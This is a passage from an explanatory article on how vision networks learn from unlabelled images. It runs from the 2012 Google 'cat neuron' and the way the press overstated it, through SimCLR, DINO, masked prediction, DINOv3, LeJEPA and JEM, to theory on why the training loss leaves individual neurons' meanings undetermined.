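| Best earlier result | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| This network without pretraining | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| This network with pretraining | 15.8% | 19.2% |

The task is difficult because there are so many categories, some as similar as the Atlantic and the Pacific spiny dogfish. Random guessing gets less than 0.005%. With only 1,000 categories, the method scored above 50%, according to the slides.

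On 22,000 categories, the network beat the earlier record by 6.5 points, a relative improvement of 70%. It gained 4.3 of those points without pretraining, and pretraining added the other 2.2. Dean and Ng's blog post credited the improvement to the vast amounts of unlabelled data on the web, but by the paper's own figures, about two thirds of the gain came from training a large network on labelled pictures. Their explanation fits the results on 10,000 categories much better, since the network did slightly worse than the earlier record without pretraining and beat it by 2.5 points with pretraining.

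These results show that unsupervised pretraining helped with classification. They provide little evidence about the cat neuron, because the labelled training could change every layer, and the paper doesn't test whether the final classifiers relied on any such neuron.

### "It basically invented the concept of a cat"

The network became famous through a New York Times article. *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012) reported that Google's "brain" had been given YouTube images and "looked for cats". Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat" and that the team never said "This is a cat" during training.

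Dean's first statement is accurate, but the second goes well beyond the tests, which showed that one neuron could distinguish cat faces filling its patch from random pictures about three quarters of the time. A concept of a cat would also cover a cat seen from the side or curled up asleep. Dean told Markoff that the network probably had other neurons for side views, but the paper reports no test for them, or of whether the network treated front and side views as the same kind of thing. The researchers themselves looked for cats, after the training was over.

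Le and colleagues had used this kind of language before the press did, writing that the network had learned the "concepts" of cat faces and human bodies. They had also presented the work as a test of whether "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that respond to one particular kind of object or person, could arise without supervision. Andrew Ng was more careful when he spoke to Markoff. He called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful", and said his gut feeling was that researchers did not yet have the right algorithm.

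Some details also changed as people retold the story. Markoff wrote that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy on ImageNet, but the increase was 70%. Smithsonian Magazine's headline, *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, is true of the training but not of the test, which used cat pictures that people had collected. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dean put the ImageNet improvement at 60% and recalled that the cat neuron turned on for head-on views of cat faces "and not for much else".

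That last description is hard to reconcile with the published accuracy. If the neuron had only 500 false alarms at the threshold used in the test, it found about 3,340 of the cats and missed the other two thirds. If it found most of the cats, it also responded to thousands of other pictures. Dean may have been thinking of the neuron's strongest responses, which could be much more selective than its responses near the threshold. Even so, "head-on views of cat faces" describes what the researchers tested better than "cats" does.

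### The cross between an ottoman and a goat

The search could only find neurons for things the researchers had thought of. *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a 2016 New York Times magazine article, mentions a pattern they had not thought of, which looked "like a cross between an ottoman and a goat". The article says the network responded strongly to this pattern as well as to cats, an idea the machine had "seized" for itself.

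This is a journalist's description, and the 2012 paper doesn't mention it. It doesn't include a picture or an accuracy figure, or identify the neuron, so it's impossible to tell how strong the response was or whether the pattern came from real frames or a computed image. The neuron may have responded to a shape that ottomans and goats share, such as a bulky body on short legs, or to several different things that looked like one object only when an image combined them.

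The method used to find the cat neuron can't show which of these possibilities is right. To score a neuron, the researchers needed thousands of labelled positive examples, and no such dataset exists for a combination of an ottoman and a goat. They could have tested the neuron on pictures of ottomans and pictures of goats separately, but that would assume the description is right. Since the training objective didn't reward features for matching things people have names for, there is no reason to regard this pattern as a mistake and the cat as a success.

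The paper reports tests for three concepts, but Le and colleagues also looked at other neurons. Their slides show the strongest stimuli for 13 more features, labelled only "Feature 1" to "Feature 13". These slides follow the ImageNet results, so the features may belong to the version that also trained on ImageNet pictures. Inspecting the whole top layer this way, at one minute per neuron, would take about 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work. Neighbouring neurons probably respond to similar things, which would shorten the job, but the observer's impressions would still need testing.

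### The paper shredder

People sometimes retell a remark by Quoc Le, the paper's lead author, as a story about a network its makers no longer understood. Le spoke at a machine learning conference in San Francisco in November 2013. According to FileHippo News' *Google’s “Deep Learning” Computers Out-Smart The Creators*, a summary of an article in The Register, he described a system that could recognise paper shredders in photographs better than his colleagues could. He had tried to work out which features a program should use to identify a shredder. "I spent a lot of thoughts on it and couldn't do it," he said.

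FileHippo News concluded that the software seemed able to think independently and that its learning processes were unfathomable. Le's quoted words support the narrower claim that he couldn't write a shredder detector by hand, so he had to let the data determine the features. People can't write down how they recognise a friend's face either. The quotations don't address whether someone could work out afterwards how a trained detector recognises shredders.

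It is unclear whether this system had learned from unlabelled pictures. The abstract of Le's (2013) talk describes features learned from 10 million unlabelled images and says that using them improved performance on several vision tasks. But a system that answers "paper shredder" usually learns the name from labelled examples, and Google's image recognition at the time used them. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explains that the company's new photo search ran on a network similar to AlexNet, trained on about 2,000 classes with 5,000 pictures each. The search used the software from the group that Dean and Ng had started.

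The shredder system therefore probably used labels at some stage, possibly after unsupervised pretraining as in the ImageNet experiment. The remark is thus weak evidence about unsupervised learning in particular, because labels don't specify a network's features either.

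## How current methods find shared structure in unlabelled images

Google's photo search was typical of its time. After AlexNet's success in 2012, most vision researchers trained their networks on labelled pictures, because these networks were more accurate than those trained without labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) notes that features learned from ImageNet's labels soon proved useful for many other tasks. Companies therefore collected more labels, and by 2017 Google had a private set of 300 million labelled images.

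Research on unlabelled images continued, mostly with self-supervised puzzles. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers trained networks to predict one patch's position relative to another, reorder shuffled patches, fill in a missing region or restore the colours of a grey image. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) suspected that these hand-designed puzzles could limit how general the learned features were.

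Other researchers treated every picture as its own class, which the network had to recognise after random changes such as cropping. A classifier with a separate output for each picture doesn't scale well to millions of pictures, so from about 2018 researchers compared pictures with each other instead. Chen and colleagues' SimCLR made unlabelled training competitive again in 2020.

These methods train a network to give similar representations to two crops of the same picture, on the assumption that both crops usually show the same thing. If that were the only objective, the network could satisfy it perfectly by giving every image the same representation. Researchers call this failure collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

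### Contrastive learning

SimCLR prevents collapse by comparing each crop with crops of other pictures. A training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of pictures, 4,096 in the standard setting, and makes two versions of each by random cropping, recolouring and blurring.
2. An encoder, usually the convolutional network ResNet-50, turns each of the 8,192 versions into a representation of 2,048 numbers.
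3. A small extra network, the projection head, turns each representation into a list z of 128 numbers.
4. The program computes the loss, which is low if each z is much more similar to the z of its matching version than to the other 8,190.

For a version i whose match is j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all versions except i itself. Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how much differences in similarity count. The following examples use a temperature of 0.5 and only two other images.

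| Similarity to the matching crop | Similarity to the two other images | Fraction inside the logarithm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1.00) = 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 1.49 / (1.49 + 1.22 + 1.00) = 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 7.39) = 0.33 | 1.10 |

The last row shows a collapsed network. The matching crop has a perfect similarity of 1, but so do all the other crops, and the loss is higher than for a poor match. In a standard batch, collapse would give a loss of log 8,191, or about 9.0. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss in the first row would be about 0.0005, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the gap between the similarities.

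After training, researchers discard the projection head and use the encoder's representation. A linear probe on this representation classified 76.5% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, as many as a ResNet-50 trained with labels, but SimCLR's network was much larger. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) lists 375 million parameters for SimCLR's network and 23 million for the ordinary ResNet-50. With the smaller network, SimCLR reached 69.1%.

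The method was more clearly useful when labels were scarce. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network (continued training all its layers) using labels for 1% of ImageNet. Its top five guesses then included the right class for 85.8% of the pictures, better than AlexNet did with a hundred times as many labels.

### How augmentations decide what a network keeps

The random changes in the first step are called augmentations. Suppose they turn a red car blue in one version and green in the other. If z depends on the car's colour, the two lists differ and the loss rises. The loss falls if z depends on the car's shape, which both versions share and most other pictures lack. Training therefore makes z insensitive to what the augmentations change and sensitive to whatever they leave unchanged that helps tell pictures apart.

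Recolouring is important because a network could otherwise match crops by colour without encoding any shapes. Two crops of one photograph usually contain a similar mix of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. They also found that a low loss does not guarantee good features. With only one kind of augmentation, their networks could match versions of the same image almost perfectly, but linear probes on the representations did poorly.

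Raising the strength of SimCLR's recolouring from one eighth to full increased the linear probe's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. With labelled training, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. This difference makes sense because labelled training penalises a network for ignoring a useful colour, such as the yellow of a lemon, and SimCLR's loss doesn't.

The effect occurs in JEM as well as SimCLR. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) introduce JEM in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*. When they stopped changing colour and other properties of the light independently in each crop, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 74.8%, and the score for labelling the regions of a scene fell from 48.1 to 31.4.

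Ignoring colour is a drawback for tasks that depend on it. A network trained this way is probably a poor starting point for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. SimCLR's encoder can retain some colour information because the loss applies only to the output of the projection head, but nothing in the loss encourages this.

Labels also influenced training indirectly. Chen and colleagues judged their augmentations by how well a linear probe could predict ImageNet's classes. Human categories therefore helped determine what the network would learn to ignore, even though the loss used no labels.

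### Self-distillation

DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, which is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the student. It doesn't compare a crop with other images.

Both networks are usually vision transformers. A typical one divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each patch as a token. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the whole picture. In DINO, the class token has no label attached, despite its name.

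The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from each picture. The student processes all of them, and the teacher only the large ones. From its class token, each network computes K scores, and a softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The K outputs work like categories, but nobody names them or decides which pictures belong in them. The loss for a pair of different crops is the cross-entropy

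H(Pₜ, Pₛ) = −Σₖ Pₜ(k) log Pₛ(k)

where Pₜ(k) and Pₛ(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category k. For a given teacher output, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the same. A small crop of a cat's ear must therefore produce the same output as a large crop showing most of the cat.

Gradient descent changes only the student. After each step, the program updates the teacher's weights by the rule

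θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

where λ starts at 0.996 and rises towards 1. If a weight is 2.00 in the teacher and 3.00 in the student, the teacher's weight becomes 2.004.

This loss does not rule out collapse. If both networks put every picture in category 1 with certainty, the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. DINO prevents this by adjusting the teacher's scores in two ways, called centring and sharpening.

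Centring subtracts each category's running average from the teacher's scores. Suppose there are two categories, and the scores are (0.9, 0.2) for picture A and (0.7, 0.4) for picture B, so both would go into category 1. The averages are 0.8 and 0.3. Subtracting them leaves (0.1, −0.1) for A and (−0.1, 0.1) for B, which moves B into category 2.

Centring encourages another kind of collapse, in which every category gets the same probability for every picture. Sharpening counteracts this by using a low temperature in the teacher's softmax. For picture A, a temperature of 0.04 gives probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, whereas the student's temperature of 0.1 would give 0.88 and 0.12.

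When Caron and colleagues removed either adjustment, the network collapsed. It also failed to learn when the teacher was an exact copy of the student. They measured this with a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier, which predicts a picture's class from the labelled pictures with the most similar representations. Accuracy was 0.1% with the exact copy as teacher, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. It was 66.6% when the teacher was the student from the previous pass through the data, and 72.8% when the teacher was the running average.

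The averaged teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training. Caron and colleagues compare the teacher to an ensemble of networks, whose combined answer is often better than any single member's. This plausibly explains why the teacher produces better targets, but it doesn't prove that the method always avoids collapse.

The best version of DINO, with 85 million parameters, reached 80.1% accuracy with a linear probe. A smaller DINO network with 21 million parameters reached 78.3% with the k-NN classifier. Images of the same class must therefore often lie close together in the representation, even though training used no class labels.

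### Attention that outlines objects

Caron and colleagues also found that DINO's attention maps often follow the outlines of objects, although they had not trained it to do this. In a vision transformer, each layer updates a token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. These weights are called attention, and each layer has several sets of them, known as heads. The attention maps show how much each patch contributes to the class token in the last layer.

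To measure this, the researchers kept the patches with the highest attention, up to 60% of the total attention, and compared the resulting mask with outlines drawn by people. The score is the area shared by the mask and the object, as a percentage of the area they cover together. DINO scored 45.9, compared with 27.3 for the same architecture trained with labels and 22.0 for one with random weights. If a mask and an object are the same size, a score of 45.9 means that about 63% of each lies inside the other, so DINO's outlines are still rough.

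The researchers needed human annotations to find the best head, as in the search for the cat neuron, but they chose the best head this way for all three networks.

Later work contradicts the view, sometimes drawn from this finding, that DINO's training is special. *Teaching Matters* (2022) reports that three other self-supervised methods, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, can produce attention maps that match objects about as well as DINO's. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) describes CRATE, a transformer with a different design, whose attention outlines objects even after ordinary training with labels. Self-supervision is therefore one way to get such maps, but the architecture also matters.

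### Masked prediction

Other methods hide part of an image and train the network to predict it. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image's patches at random. If the image has 196 patches, the encoder receives only 49. A small decoder then takes the encoder's output, along with markers for the missing positions, and reconstructs the hidden pixels. The loss is the squared difference between the reconstructed and real pixels.

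Hiding so much makes the task harder, because if only a few patches were missing, the network could often fill them in by continuing nearby edges and textures. Collapse isn't a danger here, because a decoder can't reconstruct different pictures from a representation that is the same for all of them.

After fine-tuning with labels, a large MAE network classified 87.8% of ImageNet's pictures correctly. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports 75.1% for a linear probe on the frozen features of a somewhat smaller version. Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning can change every layer. A likely reason for the gap is that MAE has to predict details, such as the exact texture of grass, that help little with classification.

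I-JEPA, described in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), avoids this by predicting representations instead of pixels. It selects one large block of the picture as context and several other blocks as targets. A context encoder processes the visible patches. A predictor then uses the encoder's output and the position of a target block to estimate that block's representation. The correct representation comes from a target encoder that has processed the whole picture.

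*US-JEPA* (2026), which adapts the method to ultrasound images, gives the loss as the smooth L1 distance between the predicted and actual representations. This distance grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The two encoders could reduce the loss to zero by producing the same output for every input. To prevent this, the method sets the target encoder's weights to a running average of the context encoder's, as DINO does.

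In Das and Chaudhari's table, a linear probe on I-JEPA's features reaches 79.3% accuracy, higher than one on MAE's features, although I-JEPA's network is also larger. Researchers have since extended the approach to video, graphs, and images with text, according to the survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026).

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2 combined self-distillation with masked prediction. In addition to matching whole crops, the student has to match the teacher's output for individual patches that are hidden from the student but not from the teacher. The loss used for most of DINOv3's training has the same structure:

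L = L(DINO) + L(iBOT) + 0.1 × L(KoLeo)

The first term compares whole crops, and the second, named after the earlier method iBOT, compares the hidden patches. The third spreads out the representations in a batch. DINOv3 replaces centring with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which adjusts the teacher's probabilities so that a batch uses all categories about equally. Like centring, this helps prevent every picture from being assigned to the same category.

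The other change was scale. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a network with about a billion parameters on curated images, then used it to train smaller networks. The smaller networks beat OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned images, on most tests. DINOv3 used six times as many parameters and twelve times as many images.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Linear probe on ImageNet |
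|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (2020) | 375 million | 1.3 million | 76.5% |
| DINO (2021) | 85 million | 1.3 million | 80.1% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 87.3% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 6.7 billion | 1,689 million | 88.4% |

DINOv3 scored only 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet. There was little room to improve, since the best result in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison is 89.5%, from a network with 22 billion parameters trained with labels. The gains were larger on harder tests. On ObjectNet, which contains deliberately difficult pictures of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.0%.

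The 1,689 million images came from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The researchers used DINOv2's representations to group the pool into clusters, then took a balanced sample from them so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones. They also added pictures similar to those in selected datasets, and some public datasets, including ImageNet. One in ten training batches contained only ImageNet pictures.

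This selection improved the results. In shorter training runs, a linear probe scored 84.8% using features from a model trained on the raw pool and 87.2% using features from one trained on the final mix. On iNaturalist 2021, which tests recognition of plant and animal species, the scores were 70.1% and 87.0%. DINOv3 learned without labels, but people had already sorted some of its training images into categories, and many of the others were chosen because they resembled such images.

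After about 200,000 training steps, accuracy on whole pictures kept improving, but the patch features became less tied to their own part of the picture. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a method called Gram anchoring. It calculates the similarity between every pair of patches in a picture and penalises the student if these similarities differ from those of the teacher from earlier in training. The features can still change as long as the similarities stay the same.

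With Gram anchoring, the score for labelling regions in ADE20k, a set of everyday scenes, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 0.2 points. The method didn't remove every artefact from the features, and researchers found some only after training.

### Replacing the tricks with explicit rules

DINO needs a running average, centring and sharpening, and it isn't obvious why this combination works. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual ways of preventing collapse to a game of "Whac-A-Mole". Their method has a single network, with no teacher. Its loss has two parts:

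L = average of ‖u − m‖² + λ × SIGReg

Here u is the representation of one crop, and m is the mean representation of all crops of the same picture. The first part brings the representations of a picture's crops closer together. The second part, SIGReg, is small when the representations in a batch follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which is equally wide in every direction.

It would be difficult to directly check the shape of a cloud of representations in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects them onto many random directions and compares the numbers along each direction with a bell curve of variance 1. If the network collapsed, the numbers along each direction would all be the same, forming a spike instead of a bell curve, and the penalty would be large.

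Balestriero and LeCun prove that an isotropic Gaussian, which spreads features equally in all directions, is the safest distribution if nobody knows what the features will be used for. A linear probe on a large network trained on ImageNet with their method, LeJEPA, reached 79% accuracy. This is good for a simple method, though well below DINOv3, which had far more data and parameters.

Das and Chaudhari dispute both the method and its goal. They constructed batches of 256 representations that used only 32 of their 64 dimensions, and 90% of the batches still passed SIGReg's test for roundness. Larger batches helped, but more random directions didn't. SIGReg can therefore miss a partial collapse, although it rules out a complete one.

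They also argue that the cloud shouldn't be perfectly round, because the first part of the loss makes a representation's length depend on what the picture shows. For each picture, this part grows with the squared length times the disagreement between the crops. Suppose the disagreement is 1 for picture A and 4 for picture B, and one representation has length 1 and the other length 2. The total is 2² × 1 + 1² × 4 = 8 if A has the longer representation, and 1² × 1 + 2² × 4 = 17 if B does. Training therefore gives shorter representations to pictures whose crops disagree, such as those where the object is partly hidden.

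The length of a representation thus works as a measure of confidence, although the network was not trained to produce one. In a network trained with their own rule, PolarReg, a linear probe classified 76.7% of all images correctly, and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest representations. The length also helps to detect unfamiliar images, such as chest X-rays, but not mild blur or contrast changes, because the augmentations trained the network to ignore them. With a larger network, PolarReg reached 78.8% accuracy, about the same as LeJEPA with a network roughly twice the size.

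JEM, the method of Seitzer and colleagues, keeps a teacher but adds an explicit rule against collapse. It has no class token and compares only patches, each of which gets probabilities for 4,096 categories. For every patch position, the rule calculates

I = (entropy of the average probabilities) − (average entropy of the individual probabilities)

and training tries to keep I high. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. With two pictures and two categories, I is 0.69 if each picture clearly belongs to a different category. It is zero if both belong to the same category, and also if both are split evenly between the two. The rule therefore prevents both kinds of collapse that DINO needs centring and sharpening to avoid. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 10.3%.

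Seitzer and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of JEM on about 140 million images, a twelfth as many as DINOv3 was trained on. It beat DINOv3 on four of the nine tests they report, including both tests of panoptic segmentation, which requires a network to outline and classify everything in a scene. One of the four wins was narrow, at 27.3 against 27.0. JEM has passed DINOv3 on some tasks that need precise locations, but not at recognising what a picture shows. On ImageNet, JEM scored 86.9% and DINOv3 89.0%, using a probe that can weight the patches and is therefore more powerful than a linear one.

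### Why cats end up near other cats

None of these losses contains a term for cats. SimCLR's loss even discourages grouping them, because it treats photographs of two different cats in the same batch as wrong matches for each other.

Different pictures of the same kind of object probably end up with similar representations because the network processes all pictures with the same weights. For example, one crop of a cat photograph might show the cat's head, and another its whole body in different colours. To give both crops a similar representation, the network needs features that can still be detected after these changes and are missing from most other pictures, such as the shapes of a cat's eyes and ears. Another cat has similar eyes and ears, so the same weights give it a similar representation. To separate the two cats, the network would need other features that differ between them and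 can still be detected after cropping and recolouring. There are fewer of these than there are for separating a cat from a truck.

DINO also has fewer categories than images. DINOv3 has about 256,000 categories for whole pictures and 1,689 million images. If the images are spread evenly, more than 6,000 of them share each category, and the loss is easier to reduce if those images have something in common that appears in every crop.

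Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (*Two Global Crops Suffice*, 2026) tested which parts of DINO's training produce this grouping. They trained variants of DINO on ImageNet and measured how well each could match the same part across different objects of the same kind. For example, they took a point on one cat's left ear and found the most similar patch in a picture of another cat. The match counted as correct if it was close enough to the second cat's left ear.

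| What training compared | k-NN accuracy | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops of the same picture | 72.4% | 31.2% |
| Two large and eight small crops | 79.1% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus hidden patches | 80.4% | 42.5% |
| One large and eight small crops | 47.0% | 10.6% |
| One crop, recoloured in four ways | 22.4% | 20.1% |
| Crops of different pictures from the same class | 31.0% | 7.3% |
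| Hidden patches only | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Comparing two large crops of the same picture was enough to produce most of the effect. Small crops mainly improved classification and hidden patches improved matching, but neither could replace that comparison. Recolouring a single crop wasn't enough either. This fits the explanation above, since two crops from different places force the network to find what they have in common despite changes in position and size.

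Pairing different pictures of the same class gave a surprising result. This pairing requires labels, so the variant had more information about classes than the others, yet it was much worse even at classification. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that the crops must come from the same picture. The variant may instead have trained badly for some unrelated reason, so this result is weaker evidence than the recolouring test.

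All these networks trained on ImageNet, where most pictures have one main subject that two large crops are likely to share. The same training could work less well on photographs of busy streets, where two crops may show different things. Crop size also matters. When both crops were a fixed size, k-NN accuracy was highest if each covered 40% of the picture, while matching worked best at 60%, although the loss was the same.

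## What the training objective leaves undetermined

A network trained to match crops probably puts pictures of cats near each other because their crops share features. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proved a version of this idea for a loss similar to SimCLR's. Their mathematics also shows that such a loss can determine which pictures belong together without determining what any single neuron responds to.

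### Groups as clusters in a graph

HaoChen and colleagues treat every possible augmented image as a point in a graph. Two points are linked if the same photograph could produce both, and the link's strength is the probability that a random photograph, augmented twice, produces that pair. Crops of a cat and a dog are almost never linked. Two very different pictures of French bulldogs may not be linked directly either, but a chain of other possible bulldog pictures connects them.

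The loss is

L = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here f(x) is the representation of crop x, x⁺ is another crop of the same photograph, and x⁻ is a crop of an independently chosen photograph. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two representations and adding the results.

Suppose a dataset contains four equally likely photographs, two of cats and two of cars. Each photograph produces a full view or a close-up with equal probability. The two cats' ears look identical in close-up, and so do the two cars' wheels. The full views of the two cats come from different photographs, but both photographs also produce the same ear close-up.

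| Representation (two numbers per crop) | Average f(x)·f(x⁺) | Average (f(x)·f(x⁻))² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crop (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Full views (1, 0), close-ups (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat crops (1.41, 0), car crops (0, 1.41) | 2 | 2 | −2 |

No representation with two numbers per crop has a loss below −2. The full views of the two cats get the same representation, although training never pairs them. With four numbers per crop, the loss can fall to −2.5, and the extra numbers distinguish the two cats from each other and the two cars from each other. The size of the representation therefore affects how fine the groups are.

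HaoChen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is a form of spectral clustering, an older method of dividing a graph into weakly connected parts. They also prove that a linear probe's error is at most α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here α is the error rate of a classifier that predicts the class from one augmented image, and ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into more pieces than it has natural clusters. The classes can be coarser than the clusters, so a graph with one cluster for each dog breed also supports a probe for "dog".

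The theorem covers all the pictures that could occur, but in a real training set, two photographs almost never share an augmented version, so the network itself has to work out how they are related. Its architecture makes some solutions easier to learn than others, a tendency known as an inductive bias. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) presents simple experiments and examples suggesting that theories of contrastive learning will be incomplete until they include these biases.

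The clusters also need not match the categories people care about. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) examines 40 labelled attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Some attributes can be recovered almost fully from self-supervised representations, but recoverability varies markedly between attributes and is lower on average.

### Turning the representation

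Even when the clusters match human categories, the loss doesn't assign them to particular neurons. In the cats and cars example, with representations scaled to length 1, rotating the whole representation by 45 degrees leaves the loss unchanged.

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Similarity of two cats | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity of a cat and a car | 0 | 0 |

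The turn doesn't change the similarities, so the loss stays the same too. Before the turn, the first neuron outputs 1 for cats and 0 for cars, so it could reasonably be called a cat neuron. After the turn, it responds equally strongly to cats and cars, but with opposite signs, and the second neuron gives the same output for both. SimCLR applies its loss to lists of 128 numbers, and a random rotation would typically spread "cat" over all of them, with a size of about 0.09 in each.

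The rotation preserves the information. Multiplying both neurons' outputs by 0.71 and adding them gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car, so "cat" is now represented by a direction instead of a single neuron. HaoChen and colleagues prove that the best linear probe does equally well on every rotated version. Linear probing, the usual test of a representation's quality, therefore can't show whether individual neurons match concepts such as "cat".

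Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that this freedom exists for any loss that depends only on the similarities between pairs and puts no other constraint on the representation. The proof takes one line. If R is a rotation, then

(R f(x))·(R f(x′)) = f(x)·f(x′)

for every pair of images, so a rotated solution is as good as the original. Training can reach any of these solutions if the network's last layer is linear, because rotating that layer's weights rotates its output.

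### What fixes the axes

A rotation matters when a step in the calculation treats each neuron separately. One such step is the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the rotation, a ReLU changes the car's representation from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which makes it more similar to the cat's.

| Quantity | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
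| Cat–car similarity | 0 | 0 |
| Cat–car similarity after a ReLU | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2012 penalty for a cat, neurons in different pools | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2012 penalty for a cat, neurons in the same pool | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows apply the sparsity penalty of the 2012 Google network, leaving out the constants ε and λ. The penalty favours the original axes only if the neurons belong to different pools, and is unchanged by any rotation within a single pool. In the actual network the pools overlapped, so mixing even two neighbouring filters would change the output of the pools that contained only one of them. The reconstruction error doesn't fix the axes, because the decoding weights can undo a rotation. The penalty is one reason a single cat neuron is less surprising in that network than it would be in SimCLR's output.

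LeJEPA's rule against collapse does not fix the axes, because a cloud of points that is equally wide in every direction looks the same after a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) makes the more general point that if the target distribution is Gaussian, a rotation does not change any objective that depends only on the distribution of the representations. DINO's softmax does fix the axes of its final outputs, since each output belongs to one category, but the layer below can still rotate if the final layer's weights rotate with it.

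Researchers keep SimCLR's encoder representation, which comes before the projection head. In a ResNet-50, this representation is an average of ReLU outputs, so none of its numbers can be negative. This rules out most rotations of the representation, but it doesn't reward a neuron for matching a class.

In practice, networks show some preference for particular axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) found that activations lined up with the axes singled out by the activation function, even when these were not the axes of individual neurons. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models. They matched each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in another, then repeated the comparison after randomly rotating one of the representations. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27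 to 0.25, but it fell for every pair of models. They also cite Khosla and colleagues (2026), who found that the neurons of vision networks match each other more closely than rotated versions do. The axes are therefore not arbitrary, although at least in language models, the best rotation would produce a much closer match.

### Why pictures alone don't determine the factors

The problem also arises outside contrastive learning. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result about the factors that vary across a set of pictures, such as an object's size, position and colour. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation.

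Suppose the objects in a set of pictures have a size s and a brightness b that vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

u = 0.71s + 0.71b

v = 0.71s − 0.71b

The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program could pick u and v at random, calculate s and b from them, and draw the pictures. The resulting collection would have exactly the same statistics as one made by picking s and b directly, so an algorithm that receives only the pictures can't determine which pair of factors produced them. If it learns u and v, a change in size alone will change both of its numbers.

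Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist whenever there are two or more independent factors, and that in each one every new factor depends on every old one. The result also holds for distributions that a simple rotation would alter, such as uniform ones. Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real pictures have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. But no one can confirm from the pictures alone that a bias suits them.

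They also tested six existing methods, all variational autoencoders, which add noise to the code and push it towards a fixed distribution, usually one with independent components. They trained networks with each method at six strengths of this push, on seven image datasets and with 50 random seeds, more than 12,000 networks in all. The images were mostly simple, such as two-dimensional shapes or rendered objects, so the true factors were known.

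The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. The same method at the same strength could therefore separate the factors well with one seed and badly with another.

The researchers also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels, since reconstruction error and other label-free scores were not reliable guides. Choosing the method and strength that had worked best on one set of pictures helped only a little on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the disentanglement measure also changed. These results don't cover contrastive methods, which use more information than the pictures alone.

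### What stronger assumptions can recover

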